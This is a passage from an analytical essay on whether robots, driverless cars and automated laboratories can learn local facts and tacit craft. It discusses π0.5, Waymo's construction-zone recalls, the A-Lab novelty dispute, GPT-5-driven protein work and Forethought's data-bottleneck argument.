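and the robot should correct its notes and search elsewhere. A robot that rewrote its notes at the first surprise would often replace a true fact with a false one. A robot that never rewrote them would go on opening the wrong drawer.

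### Homes the robot had never seen

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a Physical Intelligence model of the same name and tests its ability to work in unfamiliar rooms. Given a command such as "clean the bedroom", the model first picks a small step, such as "pick up pillow", and then generates the movements. Its training data included about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in its first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

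The researchers tested the robots in three real homes that had supplied no training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. They succeeded consistently in all three homes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put away half the dishes got about 50%, while a success rate would have counted that trial as a failure.

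Black and colleagues tested how much the number of training homes mattered by training versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of different examples, so extra locations made the data more varied but did not add to the amount. They then tested these versions on four chores in mock homes that were not in the training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

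This is good evidence that general household skill carries over to new homes. It also suggests that these chores depended very little on local facts, since earlier data from the same rooms gave the robot no clear advantage. The robot could see the dishes and the sink. The earlier data might have helped more if it had needed to fetch a spare fuse. Familiarity with the rooms also didn't make up for missing skill. Even a model trained in the test homes performed much worse when the researchers left out the data from other robots and the web.

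The robot repeatedly failed with some parts of a home, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard for it to open. The researchers also suggest that a better memory would help with tasks such as remembering where objects are stored. A person who has struggled with an odd handle usually remembers how to open it the next day. π0.5 had little memory, so the robot would probably have had to work it out again.

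Broad pretraining can get in the way when a household does things unusually. If every kitchen in the data has rubbish in one bin and dishes in another, a robot may keep sorting them that way even when its owner tells it not to. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking π0.7 to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin. It followed the instruction much better than earlier models. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when their data only showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave. It needed generated pictures of the goal to do this. So a robot that has learned what most kitchens are like can still adapt to an unusual one, provided someone tells it what is different.

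### Coaching a robot through the air fryer

Telling a robot what to do can also teach it a new job. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had collected no demonstrations for. After a few false starts, it completed only part of the task.

A person then talked the robot through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The robot did much better with this coaching, but earlier models still did very poorly because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough. After several coached attempts, the researchers used the recorded instructions to train a second policy that issues them automatically, and the robot could then load the air fryer without a coach. Across five tasks trained this way, the robot did roughly as well alone as with a live coach. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each new task,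 whereas the only new data here was what people said.

This is what we would expect of relational tacit knowledge. Anyone who owns an air fryer can explain how to load it, but few would think to write the steps down for a robot. When a robot tries and fails, its coach can see where it got stuck and supply the missing step. The laser builders Collins studied often failed back in their own laboratories, where nobody could point out what was missing.

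Coaching has limits, though. The instruction "pick up the sweet potato" contains nothing about how to grip one, so the robot must already have that skill. π0.7 also had some training data on air fryers. The researchers found two recordings of a robot closing one in somebody's home, along with related recordings in a public dataset. Coaching also helps less with familiar jobs. π0.5 cleaned better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them.

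A coach could presumably pass on local facts in the same way. Hall's family could warn a robot about their refrigerator, just as they warn their guests. But the robot would have to remember the warning for months, and keeping a written note would be simpler than retraining a policy every time someone mentions a quirk.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the largest test of machines sensing local conditions. Alphabet's taxi company, Waymo, provides more than half a million driverless rides a week. Each ride depends on facts that no training set could contain, such as that a van has just stopped around the corner.

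Waymo's safety record is very good on the whole. The company says that over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also quotes a caution from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road. A smaller independent study, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

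Closed freeway lanes have been a persistent exception. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, made changes, and began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

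The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) shows it driving briefly onto the shoulder and an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

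California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company then paused freeway rides in every city. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but by the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

### Perception, norms or stale maps?

An outdated map could explain why a car headed for a closed road. The spring closures were planned in advance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), so an up-to-date map could have included them. But the cars also drove past signs and between cones, which should have been enough to show that the map was out of date.

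Waymo gave two other causes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The second is an error of judgement rather than perception, and a car could make it even with a perfect view of the cones. The filing joins the causes with "and/or", so it doesn't show how often each was to blame.

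Other recalls contain clearer cases of cars that had the local fact but acted wrongly on it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on faster roads, a Waymo that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop. Waymo cars also stopped for school buses, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Waymo updated its software to fix this, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

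The car on Interstate 280 probably made a mistake about norms. It must have detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get round them, but it seems to have treated them as slow traffic. Most drivers know to stay behind a row of patrol cars across the road. That knowledge is close to what Collins calls collective knowledge, and better cameras wouldn't supply it.

In another case, a Waymo was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The directions were a local fact that presumably still applied during those few seconds, so the car needed to remember them.

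Perception and judgement therefore look like bigger problems than stale maps, although the filings don't show how much each contributed. Map updates can still be part of the solution. NHTSA reports that Waymo updated its cars' maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix for flooding. A fleet could also keep its own maps current if the first car to meet a closure recognised it and warned the rest. But three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame, so any warning either came too late or never went out.

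### Remembering a site for weeks

A taxi needs to know about a closure for a few minutes, but a household robot may need to remember for weeks where the spare keys are. Researchers have much less evidence about memory that lasts this long. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) finds that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes. One exception is STRANDS, a project whose robots ran for a combined 104 days in four deployments and improved over that time. The survey also points out that a long deployment doesn't show by itself that memory helped, and that researchers have to run the same tasks with the memory switched off and compare the results.

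Many 2026 systems store their memory mostly as text. The system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) keeps lasting facts and preferences in one set of files and each day's events in dated notes. A language model looks up only the notes that seem relevant and combines them with what the robot currently sees. Separate software on the robot carries out the movements and checks that they are safe, so the notes don't directly control its arm, though the robot can still go to the wrong room if a note is outdated.

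Such notes seem to help. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a navigation system that turns its experience into notes about the house, its rooms and useful skills, with references to the records behind them. The notes improved its performance beyond what stored maps and task records achieved. However, the test homes were fixed scans in which nobody moved anything, so the experiment fairly tested whether the system could learn facts about a home but did not test whether it would notice when they changed.

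Work with real robots has covered only short periods. Physical Intelligence announced a memory system in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes. *Learning to Live* (2026) followed one robot through a single continuous day, after which it could answer questions about people, objects and activities it had seen at different times. The paper leaves open whether a robot can reliably resolve conflicts between old and new information over longer periods. According to the paper, this is hard to study because nobody can re-enact a day exactly, and a recording doesn't show how the robot's own actions would have changed what it saw next.

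The most relevant experiment is in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026). The robot has to say where objects are after looking in at most three rooms. The resident sometimes falls ill and changes routine, so objects turn up in different places. The robot isn't told about the illness and has to learn from what it happens to see.

The paper cites earlier research in which repeatedly rewriting summaries accumulated errors, and keeping the original records worked about as well as any method of summarising them. This counts against an obvious design, in which a language model rewrites its summary of the home every night. In the new experiment, too, keeping past sightings available was what helped the robot search. The resident's sick-day habits end when the resident recovers and return with the next illness, so a robot that had overwritten its record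 of them would have to learn them again.

A robot that keeps everything also has more to search through each time. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a memory in which a language model scores each experience, from zero for something the robot can forget now to infinity for something it should keep forever. In one example, the model judges a 52-minute stretch in a kitchen five days later. The user has told it to keep the exact time whenever it sees medicine or valuables such as keys, and to forget most other things. This works if the user can predict what will matter, but the physicists who copied the TEA laser could not have written a rule to remember the length of a wire, because they did not know it mattered.

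### What it costs to stay current

Hayek observed that knowledge of time and place goes stale, so a robot would have to keep collecting it, whereas a skill can be learned once and shared. After a developer trains a robot to open drawers, every copy of the robot has the skill and will still have it next year. But what one robot learns about the contents of a drawer is useful only in that house, and only until someone rearranges them.

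The cost of keeping such facts current can be estimated. Suppose a fact lasts L days on average and the robot checks it every T days. If T is much shorter than L, a change happens on average halfway between two checks, so the robot's record is wrong for a share of the time equal to roughly

T ÷ 2L

In the imaginary workshop with 20 machines, testing every machine takes 100 minutes. If each quirk lasts 100 days on average, a round of tests every 20 days leaves about 10% of the records out of date and takes an average of 5 minutes a day. To get this down to 1%, the robot has to test every machine every two days, which takes an average of 50 minutes a day. Cutting the share of outdated records to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much testing, and a second workshop would need the same amount again.

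A robot that works on site can often avoid much of this effort. It sees the contents of a drawer whenever it puts the cutlery away, and a machine's sticky feed becomes obvious as soon as someone uses the machine. People can also tell the robot what they have changed, if they remember to. The robot then needs special checks only for facts that ordinary work doesn't reveal, such as whether a rarely used safety guard still trips at the right moment.

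Facts that last only a few hours are harder for a robot to learn. A road crew may close a lane at ten in the evening and reopen it before dawn, so a map that Waymo updated every morning could miss the closure. Either the crew has to report the closure as it puts out the cones, or the car has to recognise the cones when it reaches them.

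## Can automated laboratories learn experimental craft?

Automated laboratories can learn which recipes work, and they have recently begun to learn some of the handling. But their designers have mostly avoided the need for a technician's craft by changing the procedure to suit machines, and people still supply much of the craft that is needed. A laboratory is easier for robots than a home or a freeway, because engineers choose what goes in it and can keep everything in its place.

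In an automated laboratory, a model proposes an experiment, such as heating a particular mixture of powders to a particular temperature. Machines carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the model uses the measurements to choose the next experiment. This resembles a robot practising a task, except that the aim is usually to learn about a material or a reaction, not to move better.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish between the conditions a model commands, the conditions the machines produce, and the conditions the instruments observe. For example, a furnace set to 900°C might reach only 880°C while its thermometer shows 890°C. Much of a technician's craft is keeping such values close together and noticing when they diverge. A model that receives only a score for each experiment can't determine whether a low score came from a bad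 idea or poor execution.

### Designing around the technician

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them in a furnace. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain that powders are difficult for machines to handle because they differ in density, hardness, particle size and flow. A chemist can adjust to a sticky powder by eye and hand.

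The A-Lab's designers turned the powders into a slurry that an automatic pipette can move. A machine weighs the powders into a vial and spins them for nine minutes with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls. Software calculates how much ethanol will give the right thickness. After the furnace, another machine puts a ball in each crucible and shakes it to grind the product.

These machines replace the chemist's weighing, mixing and grinding, but the laboratory never learns to handle a difficult powder. Autor calls this environmental control, and it restricts what the laboratory can make. The A-Lab handled samples in open air, so it was limited to materials that air would not spoil. It also used one temperature for all of a material's initial recipes so they could share a furnace. People still loaded the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with hardware faults.

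### What the A-Lab made

For each target material, the A-Lab began with up to five recipes from models trained on 33,343 published procedures. It checked each product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed new recipes based on the reactions observed so far.

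The A-Lab ran for 17 days. Its developers first reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials, and later corrected this to 36 of 57, or 63%. Only 30% of its 353 recipes worked. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 successes, and the other six came from the laboratory's own trial and error. Written knowledge was therefore enough to make just over half of the targets when machines did the handling.

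Another 17 targets failed, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. Chemists usually remedy this by regrinding the half-reacted powder and heating it again. This remedy is easy to put into words, but the designers had left it out of the A-Lab's program. When the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets.

### Were the materials new?

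The original A-Lab paper presented the materials as new. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 claimed products, including the two that needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought the A-Lab had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known.

Their main objection concerns disorder. A computer may predict a crystal in which two metals alternate like the colours on a chessboard. In a real sample, the metals often occupy those positions at random, and chemists may already know this disordered version. If both metals scatter X-rays about equally, diffraction may not show which version the lab has made. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted materials. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order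 Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) supports this, finding previously reported disordered relatives for 22 of 35 A-Lab successes.

They also criticised the automated analysis of the diffraction patterns. In their view, even when a pattern fits the target, a chemist still has to rule out known materials, mixtures of them and leftover ingredients.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one material because it had been in the training data. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis.

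The critics were therefore largely right about novelty. The dispute over identification is harder to settle, partly because the A-Lab's developers count a disordered version of a target as a success. They also say that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Even so, many of the samples contained prominent by-products.

Even by the developers' own count, the software was wrong or overconfident in one in ten of the successes it reported. Knowing when to distrust a good fit is part of a crystallographer's craft. A laboratory without this skill can learn from wrong results, because it uses the same readings to choose later recipes. Newer software, such as the program in *Dara* (2025), tests several explanations of a pattern.

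### Cheaper protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model, GPT-5, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and a few dozen other ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

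GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each testing four copies of 78 mixtures. Software rejected any design that the machines couldn't carry out. The machines then dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed in each well. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next round.

In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which came from another group's published results. Both figures include only the cost of ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers only one protein and one system.

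People supplied most of the craft. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines, and prepared and loaded the ingredients. In the first round, yields from identical mixtures varied by more than 40% on some plates. GPT-5 criticised this variation in its notebook. Staff diluted some stock solutions so the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids forming. They tested these changes by hand. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

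This was worth a lot of robot time. The number of copies needed to measure an average to a given accuracy grows with the square of the variation, so for a plate that improved from 40% to 17%, the saving was

(40 ÷ 17)² ≈ 5.5

The plate was now as accurate as one with 5.5 times as many copies of each mixture would have been before. GPT-5 could detect the problem from the numbers, but people who knew how the liquids behaved were needed to fix it.

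Results improved sharply in the fourth round. By then, staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and GPT-5 had gained access to the web, data analysis tools, fuller laboratory records and the paper that set the previous record. Because these changes came at about the same time, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's own learning. OpenAI says that laboratory work still involves "practical details that need experienced operators". A more recent system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot, also needs an expert to oversee it, according to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

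### Can novices learn craft from a chatbot?

If language models can put experimental craft into words, they should be able to teach it to people. The research organisation Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 because of concern that chatbots might help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

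The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including videos, and one could also use the leading language models of the time. Participants worked on five biology tasks without a teacher, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed their work didn't know which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily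 have missed a substantial benefit.

These models had done very well on written tests. According to an account by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026), one model had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. He warns that the trial is a snapshot of mid-2025 and might understate or overstate AI's effect outside the trial. Much stronger models have appeared since.

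Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Ryle's view that experts can show a skill better than they can state it. But because both groups had YouTube, the trial measured what a chatbot adds to videos and web pages, not how much craft people can learn from text alone. Some failures had little to do with craft. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers to questions that a textbook or database could have answered. Of the people without language models, 55% succeeded at growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor.

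Guidance during the work may convey more. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that after a week of training with the goggles, junior scientists got results on one procedure that a professor couldn't tell from those of experts. This is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the professor works on the system and the report covers only one procedure.

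### What the logs capture

A published method usually describes the attempt that worked. The A-Lab also kept records of roughly 250 recipes that didn't. It compiled a list of 88 reactions between pairs of substances from all its experiments. If a new recipe produced the same intermediate substances as an earlier failure, the laboratory could skip the remaining tests of that recipe. This reduced the number of recipes to search by up to 80%. The failures also exposed errors in the calculations that had predicted which materials would be stable.

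Logs can also record departures from the plan. Ginkgo's plates were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but some stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received the actual times, along with dispensing errors and ingredient lot numbers. With these records, a model can connect a bad reaction to a new bottle of an ingredient, as a technician might from memory.

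Language models can also turn measurements into written explanations. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran 18 experiments on growing thin crystalline films and revised a written account of the process as they went. The agents found that the films began to crystallise abruptly above a certain temperature and grew best between 650 and 690°C. A newcomer can read and test this account, whereas most optimisation programs don't produce one.

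But a log contains only what someone arranged to measure, which might not include a detail like the length of the TEA laser's wire. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, found that some devices failed without reporting an error, so the AI agent running them couldn't tell failure from success. The agent also couldn't work out from camera images how far to lower a needle into a vial, and a human operator had to help.

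### Moving to other machines

Bai and colleagues' system comes closest to learning a technician's handling skills. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra plans a task in a simulated copy of the laboratory, then refines the delicate parts by trial and error on the real robot. One task was to load a plate of samples into an instrument built for human users. The robot had to release a spring-loaded drawer, pull it straight, work out how far it had opened and set the plate down to within a millimetre. Fine insertion became possible only when the robot could measure force and torque, in addition to using cameras and a calibrated simulation.

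The agent was too slow to reason through every movement during a chemical experiment. So once it had a reliable method, it saved the method as a short program with sensor checks and steps for recovering from common problems. The program runs without the agent unless something unexpected happens. It explicitly records a skill that technicians normally learn by hand, and another laboratory can copy it.

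Some of what the agent learned was local, however. On a machine that pumps chemicals through narrow tubes, it measured how long liquids took to travel between sensors. It then predicted 12 further travel times of 5 to 10 minutes to within 1.4 seconds. Another laboratory could use the same method, but would have to repeat the measurements on its own tubes.

Even a recipe may not work as well when machines take over from people. Ginkgo's cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes, which staff tested by hand, but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates that the machines used. Another mixture did equally well in tubes and produced 0.72 in the plates, for $8 a gram more. Smith and colleagues think the wells probably let in less oxygen. A laboratory that judged mixtures only by their yield in plates could have discarded the cheapest one.

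The A-Lab's list of reactions should transfer more easily to other labs, because the same powders should react similarly in any furnace at the same temperature. Its handling methods depend more on its equipment. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) describes a separate version, built inside a sealed glovebox to make materials that air would spoil. Its measurements were only partly automated.

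Bai and colleagues expect laboratories to share skills, but say each would still need to check them locally. A program that uses force readings to find a drawer's latch is more likely to work on a second instrument than one that repeats fixed positions, but someone still has to test it there. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether a growing library of skills reduces the human work needed for the next task.

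## Would faster-learning AI remove the barrier?

Estimates of how much data robots need usually assume learning methods similar to today's. An AI that learned as quickly as a person would need far fewer recordings of skills that many people share. But it would still need to learn the facts about each workshop, kitchen or road from somebody or something that had observed them.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the paper that separates data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. He argues that such shortages will slow AI progress but won't stop it from speeding up, or from automating most work soon afterwards. The argument has four steps:

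1. AI systems become as good as people at AI research. They then improve themselves quickly inside data centres, without needing many more chips.
2. They invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does.
3. The method also works on jobs in the outside world, although the AI systems developed it mostly on digital tasks.
4. Companies collect the modest amount of real data that each job then requires, which takes a few months.

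Davidson was still defending this view in November, in a podcast episode called Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

### Would a better learning method work everywhere?

Critics of the third step often point out that trained networks cope badly with unfamiliar subjects. Forethought agrees but says this is true of the network, not of the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, yet AlphaZero's method can master either game. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, and people now use the same ability to study string theory.

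AI companies can test whether a learning method transfers to new subjects while they develop it, whereas human learning evolved without any test of whether it would transfer to physics. They could develop the method on programming and mathematics, try it on accounting software or a complicated video game, and check the most promising versions on a few physical jobs.

These examples are good evidence that learning methods transfer between subjects, but weaker evidence that efficient learning does. AlphaZero played millions of games, and transformers usually need a great many pictures. Of these examples, only people need little data in almost every subject.

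### How far behind people are today's models?

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares the number of words that people and language models learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words, so they need at least 50,000 times as many as a person does, and perhaps a million times as many.

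Patel argues that evolution can't explain the difference by having given people a trained network, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution probably supplied something closer to a good learning method, which fits Forethought's distinction.

Larger models need somewhat less data, but size alone can't close the gap. Patel uses the formula from a well-known study of language models called Chinchilla:

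L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns), D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. If developers divide their computing power between N and D in the best way, the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 make the N term about 0.82 times the D term. An infinitely large model would remove the N term. The D term could then grow to 1.82 times its size without increasing the error, which would cut the data needed by a factor of

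1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An 8.5-fold saving is tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap, so Forethought's second step depends on somebody finding a new method. Human learning shows that such a method is possible, but not how hard it is to find.

Forethought suggests several places to look, of which in-context learning is the most relevant to robots. A model learning in context picks up a task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Forethought concedes it is unclear how much the efficiency of ordinary training has improved. Patel suspects better data has driven most recent progress.

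A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter raised a possible circularity. Good researchers can judge which new ideas are promising from very little evidence. If AI systems can't speed up research much without this ability, they would have to learn efficiently before they could invent efficient learning. Forethought expects AI systems to compensate at first through numbers and speed, with people still doing the parts of the research that have little data. It also expects a slowdown when AI systems start inventing techniques no human has written about, because today's models rely on millions of explanations and examples of existing techniques.

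### What 1,000 head cameras would record

For the fourth step, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months:

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 person-years

The paper rounds this to 300. At 2,000 working hours a year, the unrounded figure comes to about 667,000 hours, or about eight 40-year careers. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on fewer hours than that for all its tasks combined. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people, which is ambitious but not absurd, since JD.com alone hopes to recruit 600,000.

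The recordings would be an excellent source of knowledge that is common across a job. If each copier technician meets a certain fault once in ten years, it would appear in the recordings about 33 times. Xerox's technicians could learn about a fault from one story told by a colleague, so an AI that learned as well as they did would have plenty of examples. A robot that learned at the rate of AgiBot's might not have enough, because those robots never closed a zip after training on 16 hours of recordings.

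The same recordings contain very little of what one person knows about one site. Suppose a gate floods at random about once a year, and only the foreman knows how to deal with it. The chance that it floods during four months of recording is

1 − e^(−4/12) ≈ 28%

and the other 999 foremen are recording different gates. Forethought accepts that knowledge specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the person who has it, as an apprentice does. Apprentices also ask questions, and asking would often be quicker than filming. The foreman could explain the gate in a sentence if somebody thought to bring it up.

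Head cameras also record no forces, so Brooks's objection about touch applies to the plan as written. An efficient learner might infer more from visible clues, but some forces leave none. Some of the workers could wear gloves with touch sensors, which would be much cheaper with an efficient learner because a few dozen pairs might be enough. A robot with touch sensors could also find the right pressure itself in a handful of attempts. The missing touch data is therefore a reason to change the recording equipment, but only weak evidence that the whole plan would fail.

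### Data that nobody has

The most developed case against Forethought's position is *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), published four months before Forethought's paper. Reed argues that for most tasks people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of the steps. Training a model on this material is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Ryle made a similar point with the example of a stupid chess player who has memorised every maxim but still plays badly. Reed says that learning more efficiently can't help "if the sum of relevant data is 0."

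Reed is right about local facts, because they have to be observed. A million invented workshops can't show which machine in a real workshop has the sticky feed. A perfect learner might need one minute with each machine instead of five, but it would still have to examine them. The objection is weaker for shared skills, because Forethought also expects companies to collect real data. The disagreement is mostly about how long this would take.

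Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of such recordings to begin, that the first round wouldn't work, and that such delays would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, says that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Forethought replies that people learn from messy experience, so an AI that learned as efficiently could too. Such an AI would overcome the problem McIntyre describes, but the delays Reed describes could happen with any learner, because someone would still have to find out what the first recordings missed.

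Collective knowledge is harder to gather in advance. Reed argues that some data exists only once people react to something, and he doubts that an AI confined to a data centre could tell whether it was improving. Even in programming, where checking is unusually easy, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. An AI baker without customers would have the same trouble judging its loaves.

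If people pick up such standards by living in a society, as Collins holds, an AI could perhaps do the same. A bakery robot would hear complaints, and an efficient learner would need only a few of them. But it would have to be in the bakery to hear them, and what it learned there might not be enough for the next bakery, where customers might be fussier. People also might not correct a machine as patiently as they correct a new colleague, and customers might stop buying the bread instead of complaining.

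### How quickly robots learned in 2026

Efficient learning of physical tasks was almost entirely hypothetical until recently. Several 2026 experiments have measured what a robot can learn from one or a few examples.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second memory. A person records a task by doing it once with a pair of handheld grippers, the developers put the recording into the model's memory, and the robot attempts the task immediately. The ten test tasks were short.

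*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary videos of people instead. The robot works out which stage of the video it has reached, predicts what its own cameras should see next, and chooses movements to produce that view. It learned each new task in an average of 29 seconds.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on nine kinds of task that needed careful positioning.

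| System | Data for the new task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | Five minutes of data, with brief fine-tuning | 83% |
| HOST | One video of a person | 62% |
| Best rival to HOST | 50 teleoperated demonstrations, with fine-tuning | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Demonstrations in its input | 50% |

The systems were tested on different tasks, so their rows aren't comparable, but the gains within each system are large. HOST did slightly better with one video than its best rival did with 50 demonstrations, which took more than four hours per task to collect and learn from.

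People still learn new tasks much faster than robots. Most adults could unzip a pencil pouch after watching someone do it once, and would succeed far more than 59% of the time. Dwarkesh estimates that a person can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot within hours, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. But adults and teenagers have already spent years using their hands and eyes, so they have had long pretraining too. A fair comparison would give people and robots the same unfamiliar task and the same number of examples, but these experiments compared robots only with other robots.

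The robots' quick learning also depended on a lot of earlier physical data. GEN-1.5 had been training for over eight months on recordings from homes, warehouses and factories. The brief fine-tuning changed its parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist AI describes the process as closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Chen and colleagues first trained HOST on 193,462 robot recordings covering 229 tasks. Developers have therefore greatly reduced the data needed for one more task by collecting more physical data beforehand. Forethought, by contrast, predicts that a method developed mainly on digital tasks would achieve the same reduction.

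GPT-6 Astra offers a rough test of that prediction, because its makers didn't build it specifically for robots. Without demonstrations, it completed only 4 of 36 scenes. With them, it improved on eight of the nine kinds of task, though it never succeeded at packing a package. *RoboICL* (2026) also gave the same model demonstrations without retraining it. The method did better than its rivals at simulated tasks that needed memory, and the researchers extended it to three tasks on a physical robot. In-context learning therefore works for physical tasks to some extent, but it is still far below a person's ability.

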